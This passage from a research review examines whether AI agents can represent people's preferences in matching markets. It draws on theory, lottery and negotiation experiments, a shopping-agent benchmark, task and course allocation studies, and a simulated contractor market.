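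To separate the two effects, let the error variance shrink along with the true variance, so that it equals c/k for some constant c. The accuracy of each attribute then stays about the same as k grows. When two representations match perfectly, the squared length of the combined error is close to 2c. If 2c is less than 1, the expected distance is close to √(2c), which is about 0.45 when c = 0.1, for example. The expected distance to the closest of any fixed number of people met in person still approaches 1. An unlimited platform therefore beats any fixed number of meetings once k is large enough, which is the opposite of Theorem 1.

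When the representation of each attribute has a correlation above about 0.82 with the truth, 2c is less than 1. At a correlation of 0.71, an unlimited platform does about as well as four meetings when k is large. Below about 0.63, two meetings are enough to beat the platform, as in Liang's theorem. So with an unlimited pool, the outcome depends on how accurately each attribute is represented, and the number of attributes matters mainly if it reduces that accuracy.

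Assuming an unlimited pool is generous, however, because the pool needed to keep the advantage grows exponentially with k. Finding a representation within 0.5 of Subject's takes about 2^k candidates, or a million for 20 attributes and more than a million billion for 50. With any fixed pool, two meetings still do better once k is large enough, even if c is small. This is because, for large k, the true distances to different people vary by only about 1/k, while random differences between the errors change the apparent distances by about 1/√k, so the errors determine who looks closest.

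This result for a fixed pool depends on how people's attributes are distributed. In a high-dimensional ball, almost everyone is nearly the same distance from the centre. If the attributes are instead independent and normal, each with variance 1/k, true distances vary by about 1/√k, as the errors do. The correlation between true and apparent squared distance is then 1/(1 + 2c), regardless of the number of attributes.

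With many attributes, this is close to the simple model at the start. If the errors are as large as the true differences between people, c is 1 and the correlation is one third. Searching a pool of 10,000 people then does as well as four or five meetings when there are 100 attributes, five or six when there are 1,000, and six or seven as the number of attributes goes to infinity. If the error variance stays at σ² as the number of attributes, k, grows, the correlation is 1/(1 + 2σ²k), which falls towards zero. With 150 attributes and an error variance of 0.05, the correlation is only 0.06, and two meetings easily beat a platform with 10,000 people.

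Liang argues that the mechanism behind the theorem doesn't require a uniform ball or normal errors, because random points tend to become isolated in high dimensions under many distributions. That is right if the error on each attribute stays fixed while the true differences shrink. But isolation alone isn't enough, as the last example shows.

The more realistic assumption probably depends on how the representation is built. If it is built from a fixed set of messages, its accuracy on each attribute is likely to fall as the number of attributes grows, because the same evidence has to cover more of them. A long interview with a few questions about each attribute could keep the accuracy roughly constant. Researchers can check this by comparing AI representations with the people they represent.

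### When a few attributes are enough

The theorem counts attributes that matter to the match and can't be predicted from the others. Liang acknowledges that only a few attributes might matter, or that a small set of attributes might predict the rest. But Liang takes studies of romantic attraction as evidence that compatibility can't be reduced in this way.

According to *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024), data with many dimensions usually lie on or near a surface with far fewer. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) suggests that this is one reason programs that classify items by their nearest neighbours still work fairly well on data with many dimensions. If all distances were nearly equal, such programs would do no better than chance.

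*The Curse Revisited* (2021) separates the true positions of data points from random errors and finds that the right points can remain nearest neighbours even when errors make up most of the measured distance. None of this work is about partners or employees, so it can't show how many dimensions compatibility has.

Unequal weights can also lower the effective dimension. The subject in Liang's model cares equally about every attribute, and Liang leaves other weights and preferences with thresholds to future work. Suppose somebody cares a lot about wanting children and living in the same city, and only slightly about 148 other things. An agent that gets the first two right has excluded most unsuitable people, although the nominal dimension is 150. Thresholds can help further if the agent can check them directly, as with a nurse's licence or a plumber's free dates.

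### When the other person can refuse

In Liang's model, Subject can choose anyone, but most real partners and employers can say no. Liang expects that accounting for this would strengthen the case for meeting people in person. The people Subject likes on a large platform are also considering many others, so they have more reason to turn Subject down than people who meet only a few candidates.

This is plausible but isn't part of the proof, and another effect works in the opposite direction. A platform that can predict refusals can avoid them, while someone who meets people at random may mostly meet people who aren't interested. In Shi's matching model, early signals from the other side make many contacts unnecessary for this reason. Whether the same holds for AI representations depends on how well they predict what the other side wants, which adds another source of error.

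### Meeting the people on the agent's shortlist

The platform in Liang's model makes the final choice, but an agent could instead suggest m people for its principal to meet. Liang conjectures that this would help little when k is large. If the platform's best match is almost a random person, its best m matches are probably almost m random people. The principal would then do better by meeting m + 1 people at random than by meeting the m people the platform suggests.

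In the simple model with normal scores, shortlists are much more useful. Suppose r is 0.25 and the principal meets the ten people with the highest scores out of 10,000. Their scores average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, so their compatibility averages about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. Because the scores explain so little, the ten still differ in compatibility almost as much as random people do, and the principal can find the best of them by meeting them all. That person is about 2.3 standard deviations above average, as good as the best of some 60 people met at random. When the same agent chose alone, its choice was only as good as the best of three or four people met at random.

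| Correlation r | Agent picks from 10,000 | Principal meets the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 to 4 random meetings | about 60 random meetings |
| 0.5 | 22 to 23 random meetings | more than 400 random meetings |

Even a correlation of 0.02 would make ten people from the shortlist better than eleven random ones. Liang's conjecture therefore holds only if the agent's scores are almost worthless, which happens in that model when k is large enough. If the agent is merely poor, a shortlist is far better than letting the agent choose, provided the principal can judge people accurately in person.

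The principal's judgement may be imperfect too. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, study whether a person and an algorithm find the best option more often together than either would alone. The algorithm narrows the options to a shortlist, and the person picks one from it. The best option is the same for both, but each ranks the options with some random errors.

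A person and an algorithm that shortlists options for them find the best option more often together than either does alone if their errors are independent, even when they are equally accurate. Donahue and colleagues prove this for shortlists of two under the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. With three options, if each extra wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking half as likely, the person and the algorithm each find the best option 57 per cent of the time alone. If the algorithm removes the option it ranks last and the person chooses between the other two, they succeed 60 per cent of the time. The algorithm removes an option the person would have wrongly chosen often enough to outweigh the cases where it removes the best one.

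With three options and a shortlist of two, a person can also gain from working with an algorithm less accurate than they are, as long as it isn't too much worse. The person's accuracy matters more than the algorithm's because the person makes the final choice.

In the version where seeing the algorithm's ranking shifts the person's own ranking towards it, Donahue and colleagues find that the benefit disappears and the two always do worse together. The person tends to repeat the algorithm's mistakes instead of correcting them. An agent that suggests ten people to meet should therefore probably list them in random order, without showing its scores.

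## Experiments on instructing an agent in words or by example

An agent might learn more from people's choices than from their instructions, as with the tenant who forgot to mention quiet. Ellis and Huang tested this with lotteries, each a list of sums of money and their probabilities.

The participants, 267 adults in the United States, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their 13 choices as they wrote, so the instructions could have included all the information in those choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. Three times in four, an AI agent's choice decided which lottery they played for their bonus, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

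One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's first 13 choices and predicted 74 per cent of the new ones correctly. Another copy received the participant's instructions and predicted 71 per cent. A third, given no information about the person, predicted 65 per cent, so the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions added six. The analysis left out six people whose instructions contained nothing about their preferences, which makes the instructions look slightly more useful than they were.

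Two past choices made the agent as accurate as the average set of instructions did, but only if the choices came from pairs of lotteries on which people disagree. Two choices from easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68 per cent.

Lotteries may be an especially good case for learning from choices. A standard economic model that describes a person's taste for risk with essentially one number predicted 75 per cent of the new choices. For prediction, then, the preference had an effective dimension close to one, so a few questions can identify it. Two choices would reveal very little about a preference over thirty attributes, while one sentence could name several of them or rule some out. The advantage of choices over instructions might therefore shrink or reverse when there are more attributes.

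### What the instructions left out

To test whether the problem lay in how participants wrote their instructions or in how Claude read them, Ellis and Huang gave Claude each participant's 13 choices and the same directions the participants had seen, and had it write the instructions. A fresh copy of Claude that read only these instructions predicted 73 per cent of the new choices, significantly more than with the participants' instructions and about as many as with the choices themselves. So a written description can carry nearly all the useful information, and the model can use it. The participants' descriptions contained less of that information, so the limit was mainly one of articulation.

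GPT-5.4 predicted 74 per cent of the choices when it read Claude's instructions, so the explanation doesn't seem to be that two copies of the same model understand each other unusually well. The instructions GPT-5.4 wrote led to only 71 per cent accuracy, no better than people's, so a capable model can also describe a preference badly.

Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and the participants' averaged 239, or about 40 words. People wrote "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude wrote "expected" and "value" seven times as often. Some participants may have lacked the vocabulary, and others may have stopped as soon as the page let them continue, after 60 seconds. The experiment can't distinguish people who are unable to describe a preference from people who don't take the trouble, and the agent gets little detail from either group.

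Ellis and Huang also report that the two agents' accuracy differed less when a participant's text was closer in meaning to Claude's. This is weaker evidence, because similarity explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in that difference. They estimate that even if the two texts were identical, the agents' accuracy would still differ by almost eight percentage points, or one question in 13, in one direction or the other.

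When an agent has both a person's instructions and examples of their choices, how closely it follows the instructions depends partly on which company's model is used. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 per cent of the time.

### Do people know which works better for them?

The agent given the choices predicted better for 46 per cent of participants and the agent given the instructions for 28 per cent, with a tie for the other 27 per cent. Ellis and Huang take this as a sign that the best way to communicate with an agent differs a good deal from person to person, but luck could produce almost the same split. The two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the new choices, roughly three per person. Given their overall accuracy, the agent with the choices must have been right in about 56 per cent of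 these disagreements. If that chance were the same for everyone, the agent with the choices would still predict better for about 47 per cent of people and the agent with the instructions for 31 per cent, with ties for 22 per cent.

Before making the new choices, participants decided which of the two agents should choose for them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the agent that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly better than chance. But if luck largely determined which agent did better on 13 questions, nobody could have reliably picked the better one.

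Participants' beliefs are better evidence that they misjudged the agents. Those who picked the agent given their instructions expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who picked the agent given their choices correctly expected it to do better but greatly overestimated the difference.

Some differences between people do seem to be real. Suppose somebody prefers $30 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of $45, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $45 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second pair only divides both probabilities by four, which shouldn't change the preference according to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person. Among participants with none, the two agents did about equally well. Each reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 points for the agent given the instructions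 and 2.6 points for the agent given the choices.

Their tentative explanation is that people with more reversals have higher-dimensional preferences. An agent needs to know how such people distort probabilities as well as how they value money, and their choices reflect both without their having to explain either. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing whether dimension matters. Carelessness could also explain the result, since someone who chose at random would show two reversals on average, and people who choose carelessly may write carelessly too. A model that allows for distorted probabilities predicted the new choices about as well as the simpler one, so there is little sign that the extra dimension mattered much.

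### The same goal in different words

Participants in the lottery experiment had their own tastes, which nobody could observe directly. Imas, Lee and Misra removed that difficulty in *Agentic Interactions* by giving everyone the same goal. Each participant wrote two sets of instructions for an AI agent that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry, one for buying and one for selling. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 to divide. Without a deal, neither gained anything. Participants earned larger bonuses when their agents gained more. They saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many trial negotiations as they liked.

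The sample sizes are available only second-hand, from *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers. The summary lists 299 people in the AI negotiations and 304 in a comparison group who bargained for themselves in real time.

Results varied a great deal depending on who wrote the instructions, and not only because language models are somewhat random. The content of the instructions, converted into numbers by a language model, explained 63 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Measured characteristics of the people who wrote them, such as personality, explained about 17 per cent, although the agents had no information about those people. Switching to better models made little difference.

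The *Agentic Interactions* abstract reports that outcomes were "if anything" more spread out when agents bargained than when people bargained for themselves, even though the agents ran on the same model. eLLMo puts the variance 16.5 per cent higher, so the standard deviation is about 8 per cent higher. It also reports that 35 per cent of human deals split the money equally, compared with about 14 per cent of the agents' deals. People may feel some pressure to offer a fair split when they face each other, and an agent may not apply that norm unless its instructions mention it.

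Imas, Lee and Misra attribute much of this variation to machine fluency, or skill at instructing an AI agent. But instructions for haggling also reflect how well the person writing them understands it. Someone who tells the agent to accept the first reasonable offer may have clearly described a poor strategy. The goal was easy to state because it had one attribute, money, but people found it hard to turn into advice that worked. A wider spread isn't necessarily a loss overall, because when two agents reach a deal, whatever one side fails to get goes to the other.

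The best instructions for an agent may not be obvious. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people designed and refined prompts for negotiating agents, which held more than 180,000 negotiations. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), 286 people took part. Warm agents did better on every main measure of success, though a participant who thought only about winning might not have asked for warmth. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share.

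Fluency also includes what people do after the first attempt. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that skilled users push back and refine a model's output until it meets their needs, while less skilled users tend to accept what they get. An experiment in which people write instructions once and then step aside misses much of this skill, although the trial negotiations over the Camry gave participants some chance to use it. People may also be able to let the AI write the instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed participants, and their answers shaped the instructions for their trading agents.

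### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

People may not want to delegate a decision even when they don't have to explain their preferences to the agent. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours, and the experimenters told each player privately what each colour was worth to them. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, which the other two could accept or decline. A game lasted nine turns.

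Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, the model recommended a move, which the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move, and the player couldn't veto it. On every turn, players could also choose to act without the AI.

| Kind of help | Players who would choose it again | Offers made with its help | Group's share of the possible gains |
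|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 55% | 54% |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | 56% |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | 62% |
| None | 21% | – | 54% |

Players liked the adviser best, but groups gained most when they had access to the delegate. The gain from the delegate is uncertain. Its advantage over playing without AI is significant on its own (p = 0.03), but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The figure for groups without AI also comes from an earlier experiment with 72 people, though it used the same game and recruited players in the same way.

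Roughly half of the delegate's apparent benefit went to people who didn't use it to make offers. They did better than players in the earlier experiment, though again the difference was not significant after correction. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the delegate proposing larger, less even swaps that left both sides better off. People tend to propose small, equal-looking swaps. With the adviser, players could moderate the unusual proposals, and they sent only 71 per cent of its recommended offers unchanged. With the coach, they kept their original offer 70 per cent of the time.

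Only one in five players would choose the delegate again. Difficulty in describing what they wanted can't explain this, because the experimenters had assigned a value to every chip, so no player had to work out or describe a preference. Many players who preferred the adviser mentioned control, and many who wanted no AI at all said they didn't trust it. Those doubts were reasonable, because the experimenters didn't tell players in the instructions that the AI played better than people do. Players who trusted AI more before the game also used it more.

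Players' use of the delegate and the adviser differed less than their stated preferences did. When each was available, they used the delegate for 49 per cent of their offers and the adviser for 55 per cent. A survey that asked only which kind of help people wanted would have made them look much more reluctant to delegate than they were.

### When the preference forms during the choice

Both bargaining experiments assigned people a goal. Outside the laboratory, someone buying hiking boots for the first time may have no preference about how deep the grooves in the sole should be, because they don't know that the depth affects which ground they can safely walk on. An agent can't learn their preference by asking, since they haven't formed one yet.

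Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, turn this idea into a model called CoPref. At any moment, the user has formed a preference on only some of the features that matter. The rest fall into three groups, which the model borrows from the economics of information:

- People can form a preference on a search feature, such as price or size, as soon as somebody asks.
- An experience feature, such as a pattern on a sweater, requires seeing examples first.
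- A credence feature, such as the choice between two similar fabrics, requires a technical explanation.

Questions work only for search features, though examples and explanations work for those too. The same feature can belong to different groups for different people. A tailor, for example, doesn't need the explanation of fabrics that other people might need.

A small study by Saracay and colleagues gives the model some support. Its 25 participants imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features. For each feature, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. People stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation. But the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, and people may write something simply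 because they have been asked twice.

### Why clarifying questions fail in CoShop

The CoShop benchmark tests shopping agents on simulated CoPref users. Each user is a language model that receives only the preferences formed so far, and speaks and chooses based on them. Saracay and colleagues used real people's purchases and ratings to build 100 users for each of three catalogues (clothes, films and books). The target is the last item the real person bought or rated highly.

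The agent can ask questions and show a few items over up to five turns of conversation. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the simulated user picks one. The attempt succeeds only if that item is the target, so the agent has to find the right item and make sure the user knows enough to recognise it.

None of the five models tested scored above 56 per cent on any catalogue. Finding items was not the main obstacle, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94 per cent of the time on average when given all the user's preferences at the start, but only 28 per cent when it had to draw them out. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57 per cent of the time when users could answer any question, and 28 per cent when some features required examples or explanations.

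| | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that matter for the target item | 37 | 88 | 88 |
| Features a question can settle | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Features already settled at the start | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Highest success rate of any model | 56% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate | 37% | 35% | 11% |

The first three rows, which are averages per user, show why clarifying questions achieve so little. A question could have settled every feature that was settled at the start. An agent that only asked questions, even perfect ones, would add about two features for clothes, seven for films and four for books, and leave most of the preference unformed. Yet the models typically asked between six and ten questions per conversation and offered no explanations. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said.

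The models did show examples, but often described them badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 presented items that weren't in the catalogue in 47 per cent of its conversations. In 35 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, a simulated user asked for more detail about an item and got the same features again. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the item descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. Two models were given the user's past ratings, which did not help them.

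These results depend heavily on how the simulated users work. Questions fail for most features because the simulation is built that way. A formula applied to purchase histories splits the features into groups, sometimes with odd results, such as treating a book's author as something every user needs explained. The program that identified which features an agent had asked about was right only 74 per cent of the time. Real shoppers may also be just as happy with a different sweater, which CoShop would count as a failure.

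In other ways the simulated users are easier to help than real people. One example or explanation is enough for them to form a preference, and they never forget it or change their minds. The models are also no longer among the strongest available, so 56 per cent isn't a limit on what AI can do. But the benchmark shows that an agent can search well and still fail if it assumes the user can already answer every question about what they want. It also supports Rothschild's suggestion that agents may do more good by helping people work out what they want. Simulated users with complete reports and fully formed preferences picked the right item more often than the agents ranked it first.

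### Whether more attributes make it harder

In the lottery and car experiments, people instructed agents imperfectly even when there was very little to describe. This is a problem for any theory in which people struggle to articulate their preferences only when those preferences have many dimensions. The experiments don't show that the difficulty grows as attributes are added.

CoShop has the widest range of features of these experiments, but its results don't track the number of features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well with films as with clothes, although more than twice as many features mattered for films. It did three times as well with films as with books, which had the same number of features. The catalogues differ in many other ways, including how easily their features distinguish items.

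Long descriptions did cause a more mundane problem. When Claude Haiku 4.5 received the full list of preferences, it succeeded on 98 per cent of the clothes tasks but ran out of room for text in 96 of 100 runs with films and with books. Sonnet 4.6 did not have this problem, so it seems to be a limit of particular models that better ones will remove.

None of these experiments varies only the number of attributes. Ellis and Huang's design could be adapted to do so by having the same people choose between flats described by three, six or twelve attributes, at the same stakes, and write instructions for each case. Each case would also need its own prediction from an agent that knows nothing about the person, since adding attributes may change how much people agree with each other. If dimension matters in the way Shahidi and colleagues suppose, the instructions should improve on that prediction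 less as the number of attributes grows. Comparing the instructions with past choices would show whether people only have trouble describing their preferences or whether their choices also become less informative.

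## Experiments on matching people to jobs, courses and contractors

A preference can also be hard to convey because there are many options, even if each option has only a few attributes. Ranking 50 flats takes far more effort than ranking five, and the work starts again whenever new flats come on the market. A written description avoids this problem. Someone who says they like crisp, tart fruit and dislike pits has given a rule that ranks apples above cherries and also covers other fruit they didn't mention, such as dates. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) use this example in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* to argue that a short description of someone's tastes works like a computer program, which a language model can run on any list of options.

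The researchers tested the idea on 781 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. Each worker wrote a paragraph telling an imaginary friend which tasks to pick for them and what to avoid. The workers then ranked 50 tasks, with a bonus for descriptions that fitted the ranking. The tasks differed in hourly pay ($10 to $20), length (5 to 45 minutes) and the kind of work, such as planning routes on a map or answering questions about technology.

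### Rankings that people don't finish

The workers saw the 50 tasks in random order. Most sorted only the top of the list, typically by moving their favourite task to first place, the next to second and so on, and left the middle almost untouched. In nine examples that Rusak and colleagues plot, workers took 4 to 23 minutes to rank the tasks and made 5 to 52 moves.

Fully sorting a shuffled list of 50 tasks takes at least 39 moves on average. The workers' final lists were about 19 moves from their starting order. So in the average list, about 31 of the 50 tasks were still in their original random order relative to each other, compared with about 11 in a fully sorted list.

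Higher stakes and a shorter list reduced the problem but didn't remove it. One of the three researchers taught an MBA course in which teams of students worked on projects for technology companies. Each team had days to rank 31 companies and knew that the ranking would determine its project for the whole semester. Many teams still left much of their list unsorted.

The same researchers later varied the number of options from 10 to 100. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a January 2026 essay by Rohit Krishnan and the economist Alex Imas on Strange Loop Canon, reports that people's effort in ranking levelled off as the list grew, and the quality of their choices became less stable. Descriptions read by a language model worked much better for long lists, because evaluating one more option takes almost no extra computation.

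Leaving a ranking unfinished can be reasonable, since people may not care which of two middling tasks they get, or may not expect to get either. When Rusak and colleagues simulated assignments for random groups of 50 workers, more than 90 per cent of the workers got one of their top 15 tasks, so sorting the bottom half of the list would mostly have been wasted effort. An unfinished ranking does harm when competition leaves someone with a task from the part of the list they never sorted, because the procedure treats the random order there as a preference.

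### From a paragraph to a number for every task

To turn descriptions into utilities, Rusak and colleagues used a classic method from the theory of choice under risk. They asked a language model to imagine the worker choosing between a given task for certain and a lottery that gives them their favourite task if they win and their least favourite if they lose. If the worker would find the two options equally attractive when the chance of winning is 70 per cent, the task has a utility of 0.7. The model estimated every task's utility from the worker's description, six tasks at a time.

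The rankings implied by these utilities were much closer to the workers' own rankings than random orderings were. The match was closer for workers who had made more moves (the correlation between moves and disagreement was −0.38). Rusak and colleagues infer that the comparison probably understates how well the model did, since nobody could predict the part of a ranking that a worker left in random order. That is plausible, although workers who took more care over the ranking may also have written better descriptions.

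However, a model that had read nothing about a worker would probably also beat random orderings, because most people like well-paid work. Comparing the results with such a model's would show how much the workers' descriptions contributed. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, written instructions made an agent only a little more accurate than one that knew nothing about the person. Rusak and colleagues also told the model which task each worker had ranked first, in addition to giving it the description.

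The descriptions did contain information that a ranking could easily miss. One worker had no microphone or webcam set up. Another avoided tasks involving animals after a study showed upsetting images without warning. A ranking of the 50 tasks couldn't reveal that aversion if none of them involved animals, but an agent choosing from next week's tasks would need to know about it.

### Why strength of preference matters in a crowded market

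Rusak and colleagues used the data to simulate three ways of assigning one task to each worker. Random serial dictatorship, which needs only the workers' rankings, puts the workers in a random order and gives each in turn the task they ranked highest among those still available.

The Hylland-Zeckhauser market, named after the two economists who proposed it in 1979, also requires information on how strongly people prefer one task to another. Everyone gets the same budget of artificial money and spends it on chances of getting particular tasks. Prices adjust until the chances people want to buy add up to 100% for each task, and a lottery then assigns the tasks.

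Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all prefer task X to Y and Y to Z. Their rankings are identical, so random serial dictatorship gives each of them a one in three chance of each task. But Ana likes Y almost as much as X. If everyone has a budget of 1 in the Hylland-Zeckhauser market, X costs 2, Y costs 1 and Z is free. Ana buys Y outright, while Ben and Cara each buy a 50 per cent chance of X and otherwise get Z. The last three columns show each person's expected utility.

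| Worker | Utility of X, Y and Z | Random serial dictatorship | Hylland-Zeckhauser | Hylland-Zeckhauser if the model confuses Ana with Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cara | 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With accurate utilities, all three do better than under random serial dictatorship. If the model wrongly identifies Ben as the one who likes Y, both Ana and Ben do worse. None of this would matter if each had a different favourite, because all three could have their first choice.

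In the third method, a job application game, each worker applied for a single task. If several applied for the same one, a draw decided who got it and the others got nothing. Workers seem to have taken the competition into account, since only 23 per cent applied for the task they had ranked first, though 70 per cent chose one from their top ten.

Rusak and colleagues built two markets of 50 people around each worker, a congested one with the 49 people whose rankings were most similar to the worker's and an uncongested one with the 49 whose rankings were least similar. Random serial dictatorship used the workers' own rankings, while the Hylland-Zeckhauser market used utilities from the language model. In uncongested markets, random serial dictatorship gave most workers their first choice, and Hylland-Zeckhauser did slightly worse. In congested markets, Hylland-Zeckhauser did substantially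 better than random serial dictatorship, as one would expect from the example.

That last result is partly circular, as Rusak and colleagues acknowledge, because the same utilities determined the assignments and measured their quality. They reply that the model agreed closely with workers about the tasks at the top of their lists. But the model already had each worker's first choice, and agreement about the order of tasks doesn't show that it estimated the strength of preferences correctly.

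### What the workers chose two days later

To avoid this problem, Rusak and colleagues invited the workers back after two days, and 704 returned. Each worker saw the tasks that the three methods had assigned to them in one of their two markets and chose the one they liked best, without knowing which method had produced which task. Comparing three tasks is easier than ranking 50, so these choices are a better guide to what workers wanted.

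In uncongested markets, about 45 per cent of workers chose the task from the application game and about 35 per cent chose the one from random serial dictatorship, which leaves about 20 per cent for the AI-based method. In congested markets, the game's share fell to about 30 per cent and the AI-based method's share rose substantially, but the most popular method was random serial dictatorship, which used the workers' own unfinished rankings. These figures support a weaker conclusion than the abstract's claim that workers preferred the AI-generated matches to simpler alternatives when congestion was high.

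It is also unclear whether the improvement came from the language model or the method of assignment, because the AI utilities were used only in the Hylland-Zeckhauser market and the human rankings only in random serial dictatorship. Running random serial dictatorship on the AI's rankings as well would have separated their effects.

The AI also had little chance to show its main advantage in this test. In uncongested markets, 83 per cent of workers got a task from their own top ten under at least one of the methods, as did 67 per cent in congested markets. Most workers were therefore not limited to the middling tasks they hadn't sorted, where Rusak and colleagues expect a language model to help most.

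The conditions were otherwise favourable. The tasks varied in only three ways, the list showed how long each took and what it paid, and workers could not be rejected for a task. A bad match would waste at most 45 minutes. Liang's theorem, however, concerns preferences with a very large number of attributes. So the experiment supports using text to cope with many options, but it doesn't test whether text still works when each option has many attributes.

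### Course schedules at Wharton

Matching students to university courses is harder because students choose a combination, and how much they want one course may depend on which others they take. At Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, there may be hundreds of millions of possible schedules in a semester. No student can rank them all, so any procedure that needs a complete ranking has to construct it from much less information.

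In *Can Agents “Report Their Types”?*, Budish and Kessler (2016) asked whether students can supply that information accurately enough. The procedure they tested applies the idea behind the Hylland-Zeckhauser market to whole schedules. Students get nearly equal budgets of artificial money, and a computer uses their reported preferences to work out the best schedule each can afford. It looks for prices at which these schedules put roughly the right number of students in each course.

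Budish and Kessler had Wharton MBA students report their real preferences about real courses, then choose between pairs of schedules. They assumed that people can compare two specific schedules reliably even if they struggle to describe their preferences in general. The difference between the choices and the reports therefore showed how much harm reporting mistakes did. Most laboratory tests of matching procedures tell participants what each option is worth to them. That would not have tested how well the students could describe their own preferences, because they would only have had to repeat what they had just read.

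The new procedure beat Wharton's existing auction on every measure of efficiency and fairness, and most of the differences were statistically significant. The improvements were modest, but would have been substantially larger if students had reported their preferences accurately. Students had a lot of trouble doing this, although large mistakes were fairly rare. Their answers had no real consequences, so they may have taken less care than in real life. Budish and Kessler argue that a lack of care would have made a benefit harder to find, so it can't explain the one they found.

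The published version, *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (2022), adds that students found it harder to report how strongly they preferred one thing to another than which they preferred. This matters for Rusak and colleagues' approach because the Hylland-Zeckhauser market depends on the strength of preferences. A language model would be especially useful if it could supply this information better than people can, but the follow-up choices didn't directly test whether it could.

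Wharton adopted the procedure in autumn 2013 under the name Course Match. The share of students who called the system effective or very effective rose from 24 per cent in the auction's last year to 53 per cent in Course Match's first, and the share who agreed that it allowed a fair allocation rose from 28 to 65 per cent. Other things may have changed between the two surveys, but the improvements are large. Students benefited from a procedure that relied on an imperfect description of a complicated preference, because the auction it replaced was worse. Their main complaint in the experiment was that they couldn't see how the procedure worked.

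A few well-chosen questions could correct many of the remaining mistakes. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) adds a step to Course Match in which a machine-learning system asks each student to compare pairs of schedules, choosing each question based on the earlier answers. In simulations that draw on real data, ten questions raised average utility by 7 to 11 per cent and the utility of the worst-off student by 17 to 29 per cent. These results depend on how accurately the simulations reproduce students' mistakes.

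Even ten questions may be more than some people want to answer, and a language model that has read a person's description could answer many of them for that person. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* tests this approach for bidders in simulated auctions. The best version reached a nearly efficient outcome with a fifth as many queries as a standard method of learning preferences. This is encouraging because in an auction for combinations of goods, as in a course schedule, the value of one item can depend on the others. But the test doesn't show how well the model would represent real people.

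### A simulated market for contractors

Krishnan and Imas used a simulated market for contractors to test whether AI could extend central matching to jobs that a standard questionnaire describes badly. Some jobs, such as mounting a television, were easy to describe on a form with fields for price, availability and distance, but others, such as repairing a historic staircase, were not.

Each simulated customer weighted six attributes of a contractor, with weights that added up to 1. The value of a match was the weighted sum of the contractor's attributes minus the cost of searching. Both sides had to find the match good enough. The platform learned about the customer either from a form that recorded a few broad priorities or from free text. Either the customer contacted contractors one after another, or the platform matched everyone centrally.

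Free text read by a language model led to better matches throughout. It also made central matching more attractive, but only if contacting a contractor took enough of the customer's attention. When contact took little attention, customers could still do better by searching, since they could refine their choice as they went.

Most of the benefit came from the language model extracting more from the same text than a simple rule-based program could. Krishnan and Imas had expected the AI's follow-up questions to make the biggest difference, and they suggest that better prompts might make conversation more useful. But these customers also had a complete preference from the start, so there was less to ask about than in the CoShop benchmark. Adding random noise to their preferences made little difference to the value of the AI.

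The simulation can't show whether real customers can put their preferences into words. Krishnan and Imas gave every customer exact weights and designed the form to leave out most of that information, so free text had an obvious advantage. The staircase is hard to describe in Shi's sense, because no standard form has the right fields for it. But a preference with six weights is not high-dimensional, and Liang's theorem applies only when there are far more attributes.

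The more worrying result came when every customer had an AI agent. Contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48 to 2 per cent, and net welfare fell by 88 per cent. If contractors had answered as many requests as before, the share would have fallen only to about 10 per cent, so they must have answered only about a fifth as many. The exact figures depend on how the simulation models a contractor's capacity, but the mechanism is realistic, because agents would let every customer contact every contractor with almost no effort.

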